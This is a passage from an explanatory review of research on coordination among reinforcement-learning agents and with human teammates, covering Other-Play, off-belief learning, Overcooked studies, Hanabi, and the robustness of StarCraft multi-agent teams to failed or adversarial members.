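Other-Play changes self-play so that some arbitrary signals stop working during training. It uses the game's symmetries, which are ways to relabel the game without otherwise changing it. In Hanabi, for example, the five colour names can be assigned to the five colours in 120 ways without affecting the rules.

In each training game, the program shuffles the colours separately for each player. One player's blue may be the other's red, although a hint still points out the correct cards. If a player gives a blue hint to mean "play your first card", the partner may receive it as a hint about red, green or any other colour. Signals that depend on a particular colour therefore fail, and the agents have to find others. Formally, the agent maximises

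average over φ of J(π, φ(π))

where φ is a randomly chosen relabelling and φ(π) is the same policy with its labels changed. In the lever game, an agent that prefers a 1-point lever now meets a copy that prefers a random 1-point lever, so it scores 0.11 in training as well. The 0.9 lever has no equivalent to swap with and still scores 0.9. In the experiment, agents trained this way scored 0.9 both in training and with agents from other runs.

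For Hanabi, the researchers added Other-Play to a strong self-play method called SAD. They also tested an auxiliary task, in which the network learns to predict whether each of its cards is playable, safe to discard, or not known to be either. They trained 12 agents with each version, using three random seeds for each of four network designs.

| Training method | Score with itself | Score with the other agents |
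|---|---|---|
| Self-play (SAD) | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with the auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The agents score almost identically when they play with copies of themselves, so these scores don't predict how well they will play with unfamiliar teammates. Other-Play clearly helped, but the auxiliary task alone helped even more, so colour symmetry can't be the whole problem. The researchers suggest that the auxiliary task encourages agents to act on what they actually know about their cards.

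The 2.52 is also a poor guide to self-play in general, because most of these pairs combined different network designs. For tests with people, the researchers chose a self-play agent that did well in cross-play, averaging 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in random seed.

Other-Play needs the designer to supply the game's symmetries, and its agents can still learn arbitrary conventions that those symmetries leave unchanged. One agent used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". Shuffling the colours doesn't change this signal, but another agent could just as easily have used colour hints to mean "play your fourth card".

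Treutlein and colleagues found that this is partly a flaw in the method itself. They used a game with two levers and two rounds. In each round, the players gain a point if they choose the same lever and lose one if they don't. After the first round, each sees what the other chose. With the labels shuffled, the players can only choose at random in the first round. If they match, they can match again by both repeating their choices or both switching. If they don't match, they choose at random again.

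If both players follow the same plan, they average half a point over the two rounds, the most that Other-Play can achieve here. But if one player repeats and the other switches, they always fail the second round after succeeding in the first, and they average −0.5. Across many training runs, Other-Play learned both plans about equally often.

Treutlein and colleagues fixed this by having each run train several policies and choose among them with a tie-breaking rule that all runs shared. The chosen policies worked well together. But the rule came from a random network that every run had to copy exactly, so the designers had in effect agreed on an arbitrary convention in advance. The researchers therefore consider the fix unsatisfactory and would prefer designers to share only general ideas, such as repeating whatever worked, though they admit that the line between a general idea and an implementation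 detail is vague.

### Off-belief learning

Another method discourages private signals without using symmetries. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, separate two assumptions that self-play combines, about what a partner's past actions meant and about what the partner will do next. The learner interprets past actions as if they came from a fixed policy, π₀, but expects future actions to come from the policy it is learning, π₁. After a history h, it estimates the value of an action x as

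Σ_s P₀(s | h) · V₁(s, x)

Here s is a possible hidden situation, such as a hand the learner might be holding. P₀ is its probability if everyone had followed π₀ so far, and V₁ is the average score if the learner takes action x in that situation and everyone then follows π₁.

If π₀ chooses actions at random, its hints don't depend on whether a card is playable, so the learner takes a green hint to mean only that the card is green. The learner still gives useful hints, because it expects its partner to act sensibly on the facts they reveal.

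In self-play, the meaning of a blue hint and the partner's response to it depend on each other. Off-belief learning removes this circularity by using π₀ to fix the meaning in advance. Hu and colleagues prove that there is only one possible π₁ for a given π₀ and a given amount of randomness in choosing actions, so in theory separate runs reach the same policy.

They first tried this in a small game. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which, for 10 points if he is right and −10 if wrong. Alice can switch on a lamp without losing points, or lose 5 points by removing a barrier so that Bob can see the animal. Either player can also give up for a small fixed reward. Unlike the numbered bulbs in the earlier cat-and-dog game, the lamp carries no information unless the players have agreed what it means.

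In ten self-play runs, the agents learned to signal with the lamp, but in some runs it meant "dog" and in others "cat". Pairs from different runs scored 10 about half the time and −10 the rest. With off-belief learning, Alice gave up points to remove the barrier, and every pair scored 5. Off-belief learning therefore does much better than self-play with a stranger, but worse with a known partner.

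Designers can repeat the process with π₁ in place of π₀. A level 2 agent assumes past hints came from a level 1 player, who shares useful facts, so it can infer that a hinted card probably matters. Each further level adds another step of this reasoning.

The table gives two-player Hanabi scores. Each method's score is averaged over five runs, except for ordinary self-play, which uses the 12 SAD agents from the Other-Play experiment. The imitator is a network trained to copy human games.

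| Training method | With itself | With other runs | With the imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play (SAD) | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Level 1 agents scored almost 21 points without any conventions, and more than 60% of the cards they played had a known colour and rank. By level 4, the agents scored about as well as Other-Play agents when paired with themselves, but lost only 0.3 points with partners from other runs, compared with 2.4 for Other-Play agents. They also did about twice as well as Other-Play agents with the imitator.

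This method also requires the designers to agree on π₀ and on the number of levels. Small errors can build up as well. In the cat-and-dog game, separate runs began to differ at higher levels because some situations came up too rarely.

Off-belief learning also assumes that players take turns. When both choose at once in a one-step game, it is identical to self-play. Hu and colleagues suggest having the players choose in turn, with the first choice hidden from the second player. This makes the result unique, though not necessarily good. In the lever game with a random π₀, the second player treats the first player's choice as random. Each 1-point lever is worth 0.1 on average and the 0.9 lever 0.09, so the second player chooses among the nine 1-point levers. The pair scores 0.11 on average, the same as self-play agents from separate runs. Unlike off-belief learning, Other-Play solves this game,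 though it did worse in Hanabi.

### Conventions about who does what

A convention can also divide the work. Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018), in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, trained three agents to cover three landmarks. The agents shared a reward for having an agent close to each landmark and a penalty for collisions. Each agent had its own network rather than a copy of a single network, and the three networks learned together.

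The agents developed favourite landmarks. In one run, when the team covered all three landmarks, agent 3 was at landmark 3 in 99% of cases. The researchers then replaced two of the agents with scripted ones that each went straight to a fixed landmark, which left one landmark for the trained agent. The table shows how often each agent in that run completed the task.

| Trained agent | Landmark 1 free | Landmark 2 free | Landmark 3 free |
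|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 65% | 42% | 3% |
| Agent 2 | 28% | 75% | 2% |
| Agent 3 | 5% | 2% | 78% |

Each agent did better with strangers who left its favourite landmark free than with its original team, which succeeded 48% of the time, but it failed when the strangers left a different one. The strangers were completely predictable, and the agent could see their positions as they moved to their landmarks, so neither poor partners nor missing information explains the failures. Matiisen and colleagues conclude that the agents had overfitted to their original partners, adapting so closely to them that they couldn't cooperate with others.

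Shuffling the order of the agents in each training episode largely solved the problem. An agent could no longer rely on the teammate in a particular position going to a particular landmark, and it did about equally well with trained and scripted partners. Training several different policies for each position also gave the agents more varied partners, but it did not close the gap.

### Training with a population

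Lanctot and colleagues tested a more general way of varying the partners. To measure the effect, they used a table of scores like the one for the three cooks, which they call a joint-policy correlation matrix. If D is the average score of pairs that learned together and O the average of pairs from different runs, then

average proportional loss = (D − O) / D

A loss of 0 means it makes no difference which run a partner comes from. The losses described earlier for laser tag and apple gathering come from this formula.

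Their population method starts with a random policy for each player. In each round, every player trains a new policy to do as well as possible against a mixture of the other players' existing policies, then adds it to a pool. The program measures how well the pooled policies play with one another and adjusts the mixture, giving every policy at least a small chance of selection. For the main tests, they used a faster version that trains ten levels of policies in parallel.

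| Laser-tag map | Loss with ordinary training | Loss with the population | Mixed pairs, ordinary training | Mixed pairs, population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 34.2% | 5.5% | 20.03 | 26.63 |
| Middle | 62.5% | 8.2% | 9.06 | 23.45 |
| Largest | 71.7% | 15.0% | 5.71 | 15.90 |

The percentages for the middle map don't quite match the paper's average scores, which give losses of 60.7% and 13.1%. The improvement is large either way, and fewer than ten levels were enough to achieve most of it. On the largest map, the loss was 24.6% with three levels and 15.6% with five.

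The population method lowered scores in a game where partners mattered little. Both players only had to reach their destinations, and ordinarily trained agents scored just 2.2% less when paired with agents from other training runs. The population method removed that loss, but mixed pairs averaged 91, compared with 106 under ordinary training.

Laser tag is also not purely cooperative. Players score by tagging each other, and the table adds up both players' points. A low total could mean that the players had learned to look for each other in different places, rather than to follow incompatible signals.

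Training with a population of partners may not help when several conventions are equally good. Varied partners prepare an agent for more situations, but they don't give separate laboratories a reason to choose the same convention. In the lever game, the first trained policy does best with a random partner by choosing any of the 1-point levers. Later policies then do best by choosing the same lever, so each run still settles on its own choice of lever. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* reports that training populations of agents for Hanabi didn't produce high cross-play scores.

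### People have arbitrary conventions too

Some people drive on the left and others on the right, and no fixed policy suits both. In the game with actions a and b, any policy averages ½ if half of its partners always choose a and the rest always choose b, so that score doesn't show a defect in the policy. A low score with one stranger may therefore only mean that the stranger follows a different convention.

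But many human conventions are easier to work out than those of self-play agents. A partner can work out the reason for a finesse, whereas there is no reason why a blue hint should mean "play your first card". Bard and colleagues also observe, though not from an experiment, that even beginners at Hanabi hint at playable cards and trust such hints from others in their first game, without agreeing on anything beforehand.

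An agent can also do well without relying much on conventions. When paired with itself, level 1 of off-belief learning scored only about three points less than the best agents in the table, a small loss in Hanabi for being understood by unfamiliar teammates. Using conventions that people already use needn't lower scores much either. FireFlower, a hand-written program based on human-style conventions, averaged 22.56 points in two-player games, almost as many as the best ACHA agent.

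The objection is stronger when partners use conflicting conventions and there is no good neutral option. Hu and colleagues also paired their agents with one partner that mainly gave rank hints and one that mainly gave colour hints. Between levels 2 and 4, the off-belief agents' score rose from 18.74 to 21.78 with the colour-based partner but fell from 15.99 to 14.46 with the rank-based one. A fixed policy has to favour some partners over others, unless it can infer a partner's convention during play.

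## Human teammates

People follow conventions too, but a human teammate differs from a self-play agent in other ways. People act more slowly and make mistakes. Some have never played the game, and others have their own way of playing it. They change their plans partway through, sometimes because they work out what the agent is doing. They also form opinions of their partner that don't always match the team's score.

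A policy scores higher when an opponent makes mistakes and lower when a teammate does. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah et al., 2019) illustrates this with two small games in which an AI moves first and a person replies. In the competitive game, the AI assumes the person will reply well and chooses the move that guarantees it 3 points. The person replies badly, so the AI gets 7. In the cooperative game, the AI chooses the move that could earn both players 8 points, but the person again replies badly and both get 1, the worst result in the game.

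### Overcooked

Most research on human teammates uses a simplified version of the video game Overcooked that Carroll and colleagues built for this purpose. Two cooks on a grid put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each delivery earns both players 20 points. At each step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or use whatever is in front of it, for example to pick up an onion. Unlike in Hanabi, nothing is hidden, so the players don't need to signal what they know.

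The five standard kitchens make coordination difficult in different ways:

- Cramped Room is so small that the cooks easily block each other.
- In Asymmetric Advantages, one cook is better placed to fill the pots and the other to deliver soup.
- In Coordination Ring, the cooks walk around a loop and collide if they choose opposite directions.
- In Forced Coordination, neither cook can deliver a soup alone.
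- In Counter Circuit, the cooks can carry onions the long way round, but it is faster to pass them across the counter.

### Self-play agents with people

Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing together and kept 12 to 17 games per kitchen. They split the recordings in half and trained a network on each half to predict what a person would do next, a method called behaviour cloning. One network served as a training partner for new agents. The other, called the human proxy, took the place of people in tests.

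The researchers then compared agents trained by self-play with agents trained alongside the first imitator. The self-play agents scored very well when paired with copies of themselves, but with the human proxy they struggled to do even as well as a plain imitator.

Part of this drop was unavoidable, because the proxy plays worse than a self-play agent. For a fairer benchmark, the researchers trained another agent with the proxy itself, to approximate the best response to it. The self-play agents scored far below that agent, while the agents trained with the imitator came much closer.

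The study then tested 60 people, recruited online. Each played in all five kitchens with a single type of agent: one trained by self-play, in a population of agents, or with the imitator. The imitator-trained agent scored higher than the other two in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the remaining two. Overall, its advantage was statistically significant over both self-play (p = 0.01) and population training (p < 0.01).

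In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agents used only the top pot, so they stood waiting for its soup while the person filled the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, they usually relied on both players walking in the same direction for a given part of the task, and they kept bumping into the person until the person gave way. The imitator-trained agent used both pots and often adjusted its route to the person's.

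Carroll and colleagues also tested a program that worked out the best plan for both cooks and revised it after every step. It scored far lower with the human proxy than with itself, largely because its plans were based on a partner who moved optimally, and human play is much slower.

Self-play agents did less badly with people than with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues suspect this is because people can learn how the agent behaves and adapt to it, whereas the proxy never learns. In Cramped Room, for example, self-play agents kept to one path to the serving counter even when someone was standing in the way. People could notice this and keep the path clear.

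These results don't establish that agents need human data. The imitator behaved more randomly than a self-play agent, so the agent trained with it may have done better because it practised in a wider range of situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely to be the full explanation, since population training should also have provided variety and didn't help. But their population training repeatedly replaced the worst agents with altered copies of the best, which may have left little variety among the partners.

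### Fictitious Co-Play

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, tested whether more varied partners could replace human data. They trained 32 self-play agents separately, changing only the random seed, so that the agents could settle on different conventions. They saved each agent before training, when it reached half its final score, and at the end of training. This produced 96 partners, ranging from beginners to experts.

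They then trained a new agent with partners drawn at random from this collection. They froze the partners' weights, so the new agent had to adapt to its partners and they couldn't adapt to it. They called the method Fictitious Co-Play, after fictitious play.

The table gives average deliveries over the five kitchens, in games of 540 steps. None of the test partners took part in training.

| Partners used in training | With a human proxy | With skilled self-play agents | With untrained agents |
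|---|---|---|---|
| All 96 | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| The 32 fully trained agents | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| 32 fully trained agents with varied network designs | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |
| Varied network designs and all three skill levels | 9.9 | 11.1 | 8.4 |

Leaving the weaker partners out of training more than halved the agent's score with the human proxy. It also lowered the score with skilled partners, so practising with weaker partners helped the agent work with skilled ones too. This may be because a weaker partner often stands in the way or leaves a job unfinished, which creates situations that don't arise between two skilled players.

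In the main experiment, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with agents trained by different methods. Teams with a Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered significantly more soup than teams with a self-play agent, an agent from a population trained together, or an agent trained with a human imitator (p < 0.001 for each). An agent trained without the weaker partners did significantly worse with people too. The imitator-trained agent beat the self-play agent, as it had for Carroll and colleagues.

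This is strong evidence that an agent can learn to work with people without human data, but weaker evidence that variety among training partners is more useful than human data. The study compared 96 artificial partners with a single imitator trained on only a few human games per kitchen. Strouse and colleagues suggest that combining human data with varied partners might work even better.

The players' movements help explain the result. People stood still most of the time, unlike the partners of an agent trained only with fast-moving copies of itself. Fictitious Co-Play agents had trained with partners that mostly stood still. They also used both pots almost equally, much as people did, while the other agents used one pot much more than the other.

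After every two games, the participants said which of the two partners they preferred. They favoured Fictitious Co-Play over every other method. They also preferred the imitator-trained agent to the agent from the population trained together (p = 0.003), although people delivered about the same amount of soup with either one.

### People who want something else

Fictitious Co-Play prepares an agent for partners with different skills and conventions, but all of those partners were trained to earn the same reward. A person may have other preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a player who dislikes onions and picks up only tomatoes, in a version of Overcooked that has both. A Fictitious Co-Play agent added onions to this player's tomato soup, which made the soup worthless because it no longer matched any of the orders.

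The paper's remedy is to include training partners with such preferences, even though they score fewer points. This helps only if the designer can guess what people might want. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit, since their method needs a known reward and may produce poor partners when people approach the task in ways that reward doesn't reflect.

Another approach is to train with partners that follow deliberately different conventions. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested one such agent, CoMeDi, and three others with 25 people in the Coordination Ring kitchen. People averaged 3.25 with an expert human partner and scored higher only with CoMeDi. The evidence is thin because the difference was barely significant (p = 0.045) and came from one kitchen.

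The researchers also examined 5,000 situations from CoMeDi's games with people. In 2,349 of them, one convention was more than 50% likely. In the rest, none was, so the benefit of varied training probably comes partly from practice in unusual situations and not only from recognising conventions.

### Blocking the usual solution

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, create varied partners by making their usual way of playing costly. The program selects a situation from earlier games and penalises a partner for getting close to it. If r is the normal reward, the partner receives

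r − α / (distance from the blocked situation + ε)

Here α sets the strength of the penalty and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. When the program blocks several situations, it adds up their penalties. A partner that usually takes the shortest path might have to walk around the other side of the kitchen. It still tries to deliver soup, so its behavior is unusual but not random.

A partner that avoided situations essential to the task, such as picking up a plate, would be useless. The program therefore estimates ΔV, the amount by which blocking a situation would lower the score, and selects the situation with a probability proportional to e^(−βΔV). It gradually raises β from 0 to 1 during training, so at first it selects all situations about equally often. By the end, it selects a situation with a ΔV of 2 only about 14% as often as one with a ΔV of 0.

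The main agent receives the normal reward but no information about which situations are blocked. It plays with these partners for half of its training and with copies of itself for the other half. The partners sometimes act randomly, and the agent learns to predict their next action.

The researchers first tested each method in cross-play, with ten training runs per method.

| Kitchen | Self-play, same run | Self-play, other runs | Fictitious Co-Play, other runs | State blocking, other runs |
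|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | 158 | 32 | 107 | 168 |
| Coordination Ring | 287 | 41 | 166 | 316 |
| Cramped Room | 253 | 187 | 227 | 256 |
| Forced Coordination | 200 | 10 | 140 | 160 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 500 | 499 | 479 | 493 |

State blocking performed best in four kitchens. In Asymmetric Advantages, self-play agents did almost as well with partners from other training runs as with their own, and didn't need a special method.

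The improvement was greater in a task where four agents had to spread out to four different goals. There are 24 ways to assign four agents to four goals, and separate training runs tend to settle on different assignments. Self-play agents scored 990 with their original partners and 77 with agents from other runs. Fictitious Co-Play raised the score with agents from other runs only to 236, while state blocking raised it to 957.

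Kang and colleagues then had 40 people each play 35 one-minute games, one for every combination of seven training methods and five kitchens. The participants didn't know which method had produced their partner. State blocking scored highest in every kitchen. The table gives average counts per game for six of the methods.

| Training method | Deliveries | Items passed | Items received |
|---|---|---|---|
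| Self-play | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 1.4 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| GAMMA: partners produced by a model of partner behaviour | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| MEP: a population rewarded for varied behaviour | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| E3T: copies of the agent that act randomly 30% of the time | 2.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| State blocking | 2.9 | 1.4 | 2.2 |

These counts seem to cover only the agent's own actions, because two of the agents received more items than they passed. The state-blocking agent made 2.4 times as many deliveries as the self-play agent, but only about 12% more than the agent trained with E3T, a much simpler method. The state-blocking agent also caused the fewest collisions per delivery and received the highest ratings for teamwork.

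Fictitious Co-Play did surprisingly poorly given its 2021 results. A likely reason is that Kang and colleagues used only 30 partners and saved them one third of the way through training, two thirds of the way through, and at the end, which left out the untrained partners that Strouse and colleagues had included. Kang and colleagues also tuned the penalty's strength and the number of blocked situations separately for each kitchen, which may have favoured their own method.

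E3T scored below Fictitious Co-Play in all five kitchens when paired with agents from other training runs, but made almost twice as many deliveries when paired with people. Scores with other agents therefore did not predict which of these two methods would work better with people.

### Two people and one agent

When a second person joins the team, the agent has to adapt to two people who are also adapting to each other. Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, argue that training with varied partners is not enough for larger teams, because agents may never discover good teamwork if the reward comes only after a long chain of actions. In a kitchen called Pipeline, for example, the cooks have to pass onions along to get them to a pot.

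Sheng and Paleja's method gives a cook a bonus for creating opportunities for others. At each moment, the program identifies the action likely to change the kitchen most. It estimates the probability that a teammate will take that action within the next four steps, first ignoring what the cook has just done and then taking it into account. If the cook's action raises this probability from 0.2 to 0.5, the bonus is 0.3. With several teammates, the program averages the bonuses. The researchers used this method to train five teams, adding a reward for teams that behaved differently from one another.

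They then trained the final agent to steer play towards the better teams' style. A separate network looks at the last 20 steps and estimates p(m), the probability that the current play comes from team m. If S(m) is that team's score on a scale from 0 to 1, the quality of the current play is

Q = Σ_m p(m) · S(m)

The agent earns a bonus if Q rises over the next ten steps. Suppose two teams have scores of 0.9 and 0.3. If the play at first resembles both equally, Q starts at 0.60. If the probability of the better team then rises to 0.7, Q becomes 0.72 and the agent earns a bonus proportional to 0.12.

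Thirty people took part in the study. Ten played alone with an agent, and twenty played in pairs with an agent. They played in three kitchens with the new agent and with agents trained by MEP and GAMMA. They weren't allowed to talk. The game advanced only after everyone had chosen an action, so the agent couldn't act faster than the people.

| Team | Kitchen | Steering agent | MEP | GAMMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
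| One person and one agent | Pipeline | 251.4 | 217.0 | 173.7 |
| Two people and one agent | Forced Coordination | 479.1 | 435.1 | 423.0 |

In Pipeline, the new agent's team scored 16% more than the MEP agent's (p = 0.039) and 45% more than the GAMMA agent's (p = 0.0039). With two people in Forced Coordination, it scored 10% more than the MEP agent's team and 13% more than the GAMMA agent's (p = 0.035 for both).

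Sheng and Paleja report only these four significant differences among twelve comparisons. They corrected the p-values for making two comparisons in each kitchen, but not for testing three kitchens with two team sizes. Multiplying the p-values by six, a strict way to correct for that, would leave only the difference from GAMMA in Pipeline significant. That difference is probably real. Its p-value of 0.0039 is the lowest this test can give with ten participants after the researchers' correction, which suggests that all ten scored higher with the new agent.

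The study didn't include a self-play agent, so it doesn't measure how much steering improves on self-play when the teammates are people. In the groups of three, people trusted their human teammate more than any of the agents.

### Scores and preferences in Hanabi

People's opinions of a Hanabi partner can also differ from what the score would suggest. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports that pairs of people on the website Hanab.live average 17 points out of 25, while the best average a rule-based agent had achieved with people was 15. Rule-based agents had fallen slightly behind learned agents in performance, according to the paper, but people still regarded the rule-based agents as better teammates.

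A likely reason is that designers often build rule-based agents around human conventions, which people find easier to follow than private signals. Some also explicitly model what the human player is thinking. A learned agent may score as well overall while regularly confusing its partner, and the final score doesn't measure the partner's frustration.

Researchers have started to study these opinions more systematically. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) looks for measurements from games between agents that might predict which agents people will like. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), 94 people each played two games of Hanabi with another person, two with a rule-based agent and two with a learned agent. The researchers used the data to develop questionnaires about cooperation. However, the learned agent had trained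 with the rule-based one, so this study can't establish how people feel about self-play agents.

### Human teammates in competitive games

Learned agents have done better alongside people in games between two teams. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), Jaderberg and colleagues trained a population of agents to play Capture the Flag in the video game Quake III Arena. Each team tries to take the other's flag and carry it to its own base. The agents' only inputs were the screen image and the game's points. In a tournament with people, they won more often than strong human players, both as opponents and as teammates.

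OpenAI Five also worked with human teammates in its cooperative mode, although OpenAI hadn't trained it for this. Testers praised it as a teammate, but their praise doesn't measure how well it cooperated. Reports differ on how many cooperative games the public played.

Carroll and colleagues suggest that in both successes the agents' individual skill may have made up for poor coordination. For example, an agent that aims and moves better than the person it replaces might raise a team's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, while misunderstandings lower it by 5. The team would still win more often, even though it coordinates less well. Skill can't compensate this way in Forced Coordination, where neither cook can deliver a soup alone. Self-play agents from different runs scored 10 there instead of 200.

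A high win rate is weak evidence that an agent can coordinate with strangers, because the agent may win through individual skill. People who want to win may still be happy with such a partner. A better test of coordination would compare a mixed team of humans and agents with a team of equally skilled players who already know one another, against the same opponents.

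## Teams in which a member fails, leaves or works against the rest

A human teammate may be slow or unpredictable, but usually wants the team to succeed. Trouble can also start in a team whose members trained together. In disrupted coordination, one member of such a team stops, acts at random, loses information or pursues another goal during the game.

A failed teammate may be no use to any partner, unlike a competent stranger, who can play well with some partners, even if not this one. A capable player who replaces a partner mid-game is also a different problem, because the newcomer can still do the job. After a failure, the remaining members still share their conventions but may not know who has stopped following them. The failure also weakens the team, so a fair test compares the team's score with the best that any policy could achieve after the same failure, not with a healthy team's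 score.

### Why training together creates dependence

Members of a cooperative team usually share one reward. If one agent leaves half of the work to its partner and the partner always does it, the team earns a high reward and training reinforces this division of work.

Many teams also learn through centralised training with separate execution. The learning program uses information about the whole game during training, but each agent acts on its own observations during play. In QMIX, a common method, each agent has a network that estimates the value of its possible actions. A mixing network then combines the values of the chosen actions into an estimate of the team's total reward. Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) point out in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that these estimates assume every agent will choose its best action, so they become inaccurate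 when one doesn't.

An agent's network may also encode what its teammates are about to do. In the task with three landmarks, Matiisen and colleagues used a simple classifier to predict from one agent's internal activity where a teammate would end up. It was right 50% to 70% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. An agent that relies on such information does well only while its teammates behave as they did in training.

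Suppose two robots move goods in a warehouse. Together they can carry a heavy crate worth 10 points, but if one of them is broken, the crate falls and they lose 10. Or each can carry light boxes alone for 4 points. They can also give up 1 point to test whether both work, and then choose the better option. The numbers are invented, and only one of the robots ever breaks.

| Plan | Both robots work | One is broken | Average if one is broken 20% of the time |
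|---|---|---|---|
| Carry the crate | 10 | −10 | 6 |
| Carry light boxes | 8 | 4 | 7.2 |
| Test first | 9 | 3 | 7.8 |

If robots never break down while training together, they learn to carry the crate, which is the best plan with a reliable partner and the worst with an unreliable one. They have no reason to learn to test each other, because testing a partner that never breaks down only loses a point.

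In *Coach-assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unexpected Crashed Agents*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) produced this kind of dependence in a game played on a small grid. Two agents, each seeing only its own position, had to touch two buttons within 20 steps. After training with QMIX, each agent went straight to the button nearest to it. When the researchers made one agent stay still, the other touched its own button and then wandered around without trying the second. An agent that had trained with occasional crashes went on to the second button. That habit has almost no downside in ordinary play, because the game ends once the agents have touched both buttons, but ordinary training gave the agents little reason to learn it.

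### The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge

Researchers often study disrupted teams in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of small StarCraft II battles without base-building (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019). A separate agent controls each unit and sees only a limited area around it, while the game's hand-written rules control the enemy army. The agents share a reward for damaging and killing enemies and for winning, and they lose if time runs out. A later version, SMACv2, varies the units and starting positions.

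Each map is named after its units. On 2s3z, for example, each side has two Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, and three Zealots, which fight at close range. Good teams concentrate their fire on one enemy at a time and retreat from enemies with a shorter range, so that those enemies chase them instead of attacking.

Because the enemy is scripted, these battles mainly test how the agents work with one another. The agents lose teammates in ordinary battles too, so a missing member isn't new to them, but they are less likely to have trained with a healthy member that no longer helps. Samvelyan and colleagues note that an agent can't distinguish a dead teammate from one that is too far away to see.

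### One disturbed Stalker

Lin and colleagues trained a QMIX team on 2s3z, then took over one of its Stalkers while the other four members kept their trained policies. Each row covers 500 games.

| How the Stalker chose its actions | Average team reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Its trained policy | 20.00 | 99.8% |
| At random | 11.10 | 3.4% |
| The action its own network rated lowest | 10.52 | 1.0% |
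| A policy trained to lower the team's reward | 9.39 | 0% |

The adversarial policy in the last row attacks from inside the team. It moved the Stalker away at once, hid it until the team was nearly defeated, then sent it towards the enemy to die. Sometimes it also lured teammates away.

Lin and colleagues then left the Stalker's network in control but altered its observations to make it choose harmful actions. The team's win rate fell from 98.9% to 0%. Each observation contained 96 numbers between −1 and 1, and the changes to them added up to 8.33 on average. A broken sensor would be very unlikely to produce such errors, because the attackers searched for harmful changes while the game was running. They needed the Stalker's observations and the weights of its network to do this.

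The random case was almost as damaging and doesn't require such an attacker. But the two sides in 2s3z are evenly matched, so a useless Stalker leaves four units fighting five. Even a well-coordinated team of four might lose most of these battles. Lin and colleagues report no test with a team trained to fight without the Stalker, so their figures don't show how much of the damage came from lost coordination and how much from being a unit short.

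*Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that teams trained with QMIX or another method, MAPPO, won every undisturbed game on 2s3z and on 11m, a map with eleven Marines. Neither method was robust when an attacker controlled one member's actions. Losing one Marine's firepower shouldn't be enough to defeat the team on 11m, because ten trained Marines beat eleven scripted ones almost every time on a standard SMAC map. The controlled Marine first fled and then interfered with the others, who had not trained with such a teammate.

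### Practising with members that fail

One remedy is to make members fail during training. Zhao and colleagues gave each agent a probability α of crashing at the start of a game and staying crashed until the end. Even at α = 10%, at least one agent in a team of eight crashes in 57% of games.

If agents crash too often at first, the team may never learn to cooperate. The program therefore adjusts the rate to the team's performance:

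new α = α + ρ · (I − α)

I is 1 if the team's performance reaches a chosen threshold and 0 otherwise, and ρ sets the size of the adjustment. With ρ = 0.01 and α = 10%, reaching the threshold raises the rate to 10.9%, while missing it lowers the rate to 9.9%.

The researchers tested the method in SMAC with crashed units acting at random. On two of their four maps, the team had enough of an advantage that a crash didn't greatly change the difficulty, which addresses the problem with 2s3z. On one of these two maps, eight Stalkers trained with ordinary QMIX had learned only to keep attacking. That was enough when all eight worked, but after a crash they needed to draw some enemies away and concentrate their fire on the rest. Zhao and colleagues report that adjusting the crash rate during training gave more consistent results across different test crash rates than keeping it fixed or raising it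 steadily.

Random failures often happen when they do little harm. Mguni, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction*, instead trained a second program, the Switcher, to choose which team member fails and when. If the team earns r in a step, the Switcher receives −r, or −r − c if it causes a failure. The penalty c makes causing a failure worthwhile only when it does enough damage. In a traffic game, the Switcher concentrated the failures it caused at junctions, entrances and exits.

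The table gives average returns in games with faults, for agents trained with and without the Switcher. VDN is a simpler relative of QMIX that adds up the agents' values. In the foraging game, agents often have to work together to collect food.

| Game | Base method | Without the Switcher | With the Switcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMAC, three Marines | QMIX | 1.14 | 2.45 |
| SMAC, three Marines | VDN | 2.57 | 5.57 |
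| SMAC, eight Marines | QMIX | 4.18 | 4.57 |
| Foraging | QMIX | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| Foraging | VDN | 0.94 | 0.97 |

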